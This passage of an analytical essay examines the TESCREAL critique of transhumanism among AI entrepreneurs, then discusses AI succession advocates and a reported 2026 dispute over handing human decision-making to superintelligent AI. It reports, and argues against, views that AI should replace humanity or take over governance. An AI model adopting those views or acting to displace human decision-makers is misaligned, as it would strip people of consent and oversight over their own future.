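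Brennan objects that Torres infers shared beliefs from shared premises. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, just as nobody could deduce a Republican's tax policy from a belief in elections. Torres's definitions encourage the mistake. The Truthdig article first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Under the looser definition, every extropian automatically counts, because Torres describes Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of transhumanism, and a billionaire can count for having praised two books.

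Brennan also doubts that the thought experiments Torres cites have much effect on anyone's conduct. Torres asks what believers would refuse to do for a future with trillions of people. Brennan answers that those who fear AI usually expect it within decades and think the danger is substantial, so concern for people now alive is enough to justify their worry. On this account the main disagreement is factual, because anyone who expected AI to cause extinction within thirty years would give it priority over climate change. Brennan is right about most AI safety researchers, but this doesn't answer the objection to people, including some philosophers, who do weigh the living against astronomical numbers of future lives. Brennan spends many more words on Torres's hostility to economic growth, which is irrelevant to whether the seven ideologies belong together.

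Hughes has a personal reason to object to the TESCREAL thesis, because he is a transhumanist who has criticised both singularitarians and billionaires. He and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, replied in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They liken the thesis to a conspiracy theory because it ties together people with opposed politics, and they want the left to develop its own futurism instead of leaving the subject to its opponents. They discussed the acronym's faults and the limits of "bourgeois futurism" again on the podcast Bungacast in 2025. Gebru and Torres do not allege a secret plot, and most of their evidence is public. Hughes's own career is a better argument against the thesis than the comparison to a conspiracy theory, because a social democrat who wants public control of technology fits badly into a bundle that includes Andreessen.

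*Against TESCREALISM* objects that Torres treats an ideology's influence on AI as a reason to include it in the bundle. It argues that the politics of the Democratic Party are also influential among people who build AI, yet nobody includes them in the bundle.

The two sides often argue about different questions. The entrepreneurs might share the movement's doctrine, have taken their ideas from it, call themselves transhumanists, or use its ideas to justify their businesses. Each of these could be true without the others.

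### Doctrine

The table compares the Transhumanist Declaration with what four entrepreneurs have said or done. It puts the Declaration's eight points into five groups, with points 1 and 2 together because they concern human potential and points 3 to 5 together because they concern danger.

| Declaration | Thiel | Musk | Altman | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: overcoming human limits | Wants to defeat ageing and transform the body | Wants implants and a settlement on Mars, but not very long lives | Expects a merger with machines; funds longevity research | Expects AI to raise intelligence and cure all diseases |
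| 3–5: studying and reducing grave risks | Early donor to AI safety research; now also fears a world state that promises safety | Says AI "could kill us all"; funded safety research | Signed a 2023 warning about extinction | Thinks doom very unlikely; opposes slowing AI |
| 6: rights, solidarity, future generations | Doubts that freedom and democracy are compatible | Stresses the survival of consciousness; helped cut American foreign aid | Helped pay for a trial of basic income | Trusts markets; rejects basic income |
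| 7: welfare of all sentient beings | Has said little | Sides with humans over AI | Has said little | Says AI is not alive and wants nothing |
| 8: personal choice over enhancement | Wants people to be able to change their whole bodies | Offers implants to volunteers | Thinks a merger has already begun through phones | Calls technology liberating |

All four entrepreneurs share the Declaration's hopes for human potential, but none clearly accepts the rest of it. Andreessen comes closest to rejecting points 3 to 5 outright. In a 2023 manifesto, he listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. Musk shares the Declaration's concern about risk, but not its concern for solidarity "with all people around the globe" or for artificial minds.

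A critic could fairly answer that some transhumanists, such as Moravec, do not live up to point 6 either. But Baily and colleagues also left out the belief most important to Gebru and Torres's critique. Their Declaration never calls for building superintelligent AI, and it mentions "future artificial intellects" only as beings whose welfare would count. So the entrepreneurs share part of transhumanist doctrine, but it does not include some of their strongest convictions about AI.

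### Lineage

Gebru and Torres have a much better case on origins, which rests on more than association because some of the entrepreneurs have acknowledged the influence themselves. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped the AI company DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky came out of the extropian email list. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, one of their first investors, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

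Truthdig lists more links. Larry Page personally hired Kurzweil at Google. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Ben Goertzel, a former extropian who was later vice chairman of Humanity+, gave AGI its name. Musk shared a paper by Bostrom in 2022 with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written", and called the philosopher William MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

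These entrepreneurs also had influences outside transhumanism. In an interview with the magazine Tablet on 1 December 2026, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation, Musk said that reading Schopenhauer and Nietzsche at about twelve had been a mistake and that Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* had rescued him. He took from Adams, not from the extropians, the idea that people don't yet know which questions to ask about the universe and must expand consciousness to find out.

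The ambition to build AGI is also older than the movement. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. The scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Transhumanists kept the goal alive in the decades when most researchers had turned to narrower problems, and they supplied much of the talk of salvation and extinction that now surrounds it.

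Transhumanism influenced the views of Altman, Musk, Thiel and the founders of DeepMind. Its influence on Bezos is faint or invisible, and nobody has shown that Armstrong's dislike of old age came from transhumanists.

### Self-identification

None of the entrepreneurs discussed earlier has adopted the word "transhumanist". Andreessen came closest to accepting any such label when his Twitter profile for a while included "TESCREAList". He had evidently picked up the word from critics, and he listed it beside "cyberpunk activist" and "embracer of variance", so it reads more as a taunt than an admission. Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, asked Torres in an interview whether many people really accept the whole bundle.

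Judged by whether they call themselves transhumanists, the entrepreneurs are not, but this test is weak because people have good reasons to avoid an unpopular name. A politician who denies being a populist may still be one. Claiming the name is better evidence than avoiding it. Hughes calls himself a transhumanist and wants public insurance to cover longevity drugs, so the term is not limited to people who share the entrepreneurs' views. Among members who answered the movement's own surveys, more were on the left than were libertarian.

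### Function

Whatever the entrepreneurs believe, the ideas might serve mainly to make ordinary business decisions look noble. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes this case from two essays, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman divides history into ages, with AI as the next, while Amodei describes AI as speeding humanity towards values it was already approaching. Presented like this, the choices of particular firms and investors look like the course of history, and anyone who objects seems to be resisting the inevitable.

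Andreessen goes further and treats speed as a duty. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying that deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody slowed it down, are "a form of murder". The reasoning resembles Bostrom's fable of the dragon, in which every day of delay costs lives. But Bostrom's fable argues for attacking something that is already killing people, and he gives priority to preventing catastrophes that would be worse than delay. Andreessen's argument omits that priority, which suits his interests as an investor in AI companies.

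Beliefs about the far future probably brought AGI companies into existence earlier than the profit motive alone would have. Around 2010 hardly any investor expected to make money from AGI, but Thiel and Tallinn backed DeepMind anyway, and in 2015 Musk, Altman and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit. Since then, profit has become a reason to invest in AI too. Microsoft would be spending heavily on AI today even if nobody there had read Bostrom. Musk still says he started OpenAI to protect humanity, but he conceded in court in April 2026 that his own AI company, xAI, is for profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

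Opponents of the firms also draw on transhumanist ideas, so the ideas are more than an excuse for what the firms do. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt AI research, by force if necessary, and the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause. Companies can also justify their work without transhumanism. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) treats transhumanism as one recent expression of a broader faith that technology drives history and solves social problems better than anything else can. Californian entrepreneurs had that faith long before most of them had heard of the idea of posthumans.

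Transhumanist ideas helped to start the race for AGI, but now they mostly make it seem nobler. Profit is enough to explain anti-ageing companies, which would like to sell a drug that a billion people want.

### Improving people or replacing them

Transhumanism differs most from the views of some people in AI over who should enjoy the future. Anti-ageing drugs and memory implants are for people who go on living, and uploading is meant to preserve the person without the body. By contrast, an AI that took over from humanity would not be a continuation of any person, however much it had learned from human writing.

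Torres uses the term "digital eugenics" for both uploading and AI succession, and distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving any successors. Somebody who cares only about final extinction can sincerely campaign against "human extinction" and still be content for AI to replace every human, especially if they count the AI as human. Torres thinks that many people in AI do this, and that outsiders agree with them without noticing the distinction.

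Bostrom's definition of existential risk does not necessarily cover human extinction. If flourishing machines replaced humanity, intelligent life originating on Earth would survive, so the outcome might not count as an existential catastrophe. The definition does not imply that this outcome would be acceptable, but anyone worried about the survival of people needs to state that concern separately.

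Some writers openly welcome succession. In a 2017 article, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives, they should arrange their own extinction to make room for them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2023 talk "AI Succession" that people should prepare for the handover instead of resisting it. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium on the "worthy successor" in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025. Torres also cites the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out, and some who consider having babies unethical. Lanier named nobody, so his remark is evidence only that such people exist.

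Others accept succession only under certain conditions. Yudkowsky, whom Torres also quotes, has said he would give up humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences who cared for one another and enjoyed life, but he denies that people face this choice. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it. Unlike Shiller, who sees an artificial successor as a reason for humanity to disappear, they consider one only as a precaution in case climate change or an incurable virus brings the species close to extinction anyway.

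Moravec, who expected robots to supersede people, sat on the extropians' board, so the idea is part of transhumanism's past. But effective accelerationism, a movement for unrestrained technological growth co-founded by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, distinguished itself from transhumanism in its 2022 founding notes by disclaiming any special allegiance to biological life.

### The quarrel over "speciesism"

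Musk and Page argued about this difference. Musk described the argument under oath in Oakland in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk called this insane, and Page called him a "speciesist". Musk added that Page stopped speaking to him after he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk told the jury OpenAI existed because of the insult.

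The story helped Musk's case because it presented him as having founded OpenAI for humanity's sake. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) gives a milder account of a similar argument, in which Page says things will almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Someone can believe that and still expect humans to benefit too.

Philosophers coined "speciesism" for a prejudice in favour of one's own species, usually shown in the treatment of animals. If a machine could suffer as much as a person, ignoring its suffering because it was a machine would be speciesist, and transhumanists who follow More would agree. But a person can object to the killing of everybody alive without being speciesist. Similarly, people who condemn cruelty to pigs do not think pigs should replace humans. If Musk reports the insult accurately, Page confused a claim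 to equal consideration with a claim to take over.

In the Tablet interview Musk still placed himself on what he called the human team, but he shared some of Page's forecast. He thought humans might be only the boot program for digital superintelligence, a metaphor Altman had used in 2017, and that machines might come to have millions of times as much intelligence as all living things. He hoped a superintelligence would watch over people, and proposed giving AI the goal of maximising humanity's total freedom of action. That is closer to point 8 than anything else Musk has said, although maximising the total might mean taking much freedom from some people to give more to others.

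### Handing decisions to AI

Humans might also survive but no longer be in charge. In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about that possibility. Axios reported that month, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

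Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called the idea that he favoured surrendering human free will "absurd", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

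Amodei's distinction is sound at the extremes. A passenger in a driverless car, for example, gives up steering but still chooses the destination. The distinction is less helpful in between, where an AI might decide who gets a kidney or a loan, because an AI that completes enough of these tasks is doing much of what a government does. Altman and Wang compete with Anthropic, so they risk little by defending free will. Altman has also recommended merging with machines, which would make it hard to tell which decisions were still human.

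This dispute isn't about succession, since Anthropic's employees were not proposing that people die out. It isn't about enhancement either, because a person who defers to a wiser machine does not become wiser.

### All sentience and individual choice

Page could appeal to the Declaration's seventh point, on the well-being of all sentience. A transhumanist who ignored the suffering of conscious machines would violate it. But point 7 lists humans first and covers artificial minds only if they are sentient, which nobody can reliably test. If humanity's successors turned out to feel nothing, there would be no one left to whom anything mattered.

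Point 7 is also dangerous if taken alone. Suppose there were a million conscious AIs for every human, all with equally good lives. In a simple sum of well-being, humanity would account for about one part in a million, and a tiny improvement in the machines' lives would outweigh the death of every human. The Declaration avoids this conclusion only because point 6 commits its supporters to individual rights and the dignity of all people. Bostrom objects to replacing the existing population on the same grounds.

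Individual choice counts more plainly against succession. Under point 8 of the Declaration, an adult may take a drug, accept an implant or try to become an upload. But nobody could consent to extinction on behalf of eight billion others, as Shiller's proposal would require if some of them refused. The same objection applies to handing government over to AI. A woman who lets an AI choose her investments can change her mind next month, but if a few companies let AI run her country, she has not chosen it and may be unable to undo it. On that question the Declaration supports Altman's and Amodei's stated position, that people should stay in control, over the view Axios attributed to some of Anthropic's staff.

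It leaves one case open. Over several centuries, people might individually choose to upload themselves or to have no children, until the last biological human died of old age. Torres would call this terminal extinction. A strict believer in morphological freedom would not object, because nobody would have been forced, but a conservative in G. A. Cohen's sense would mourn the loss of something valuable.

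A more likely danger is that people who want to remain as they are would find it harder each decade. They would need land, energy and legal protection in a world full of far more capable beings, and a promise not to force them to change would provide none of those.
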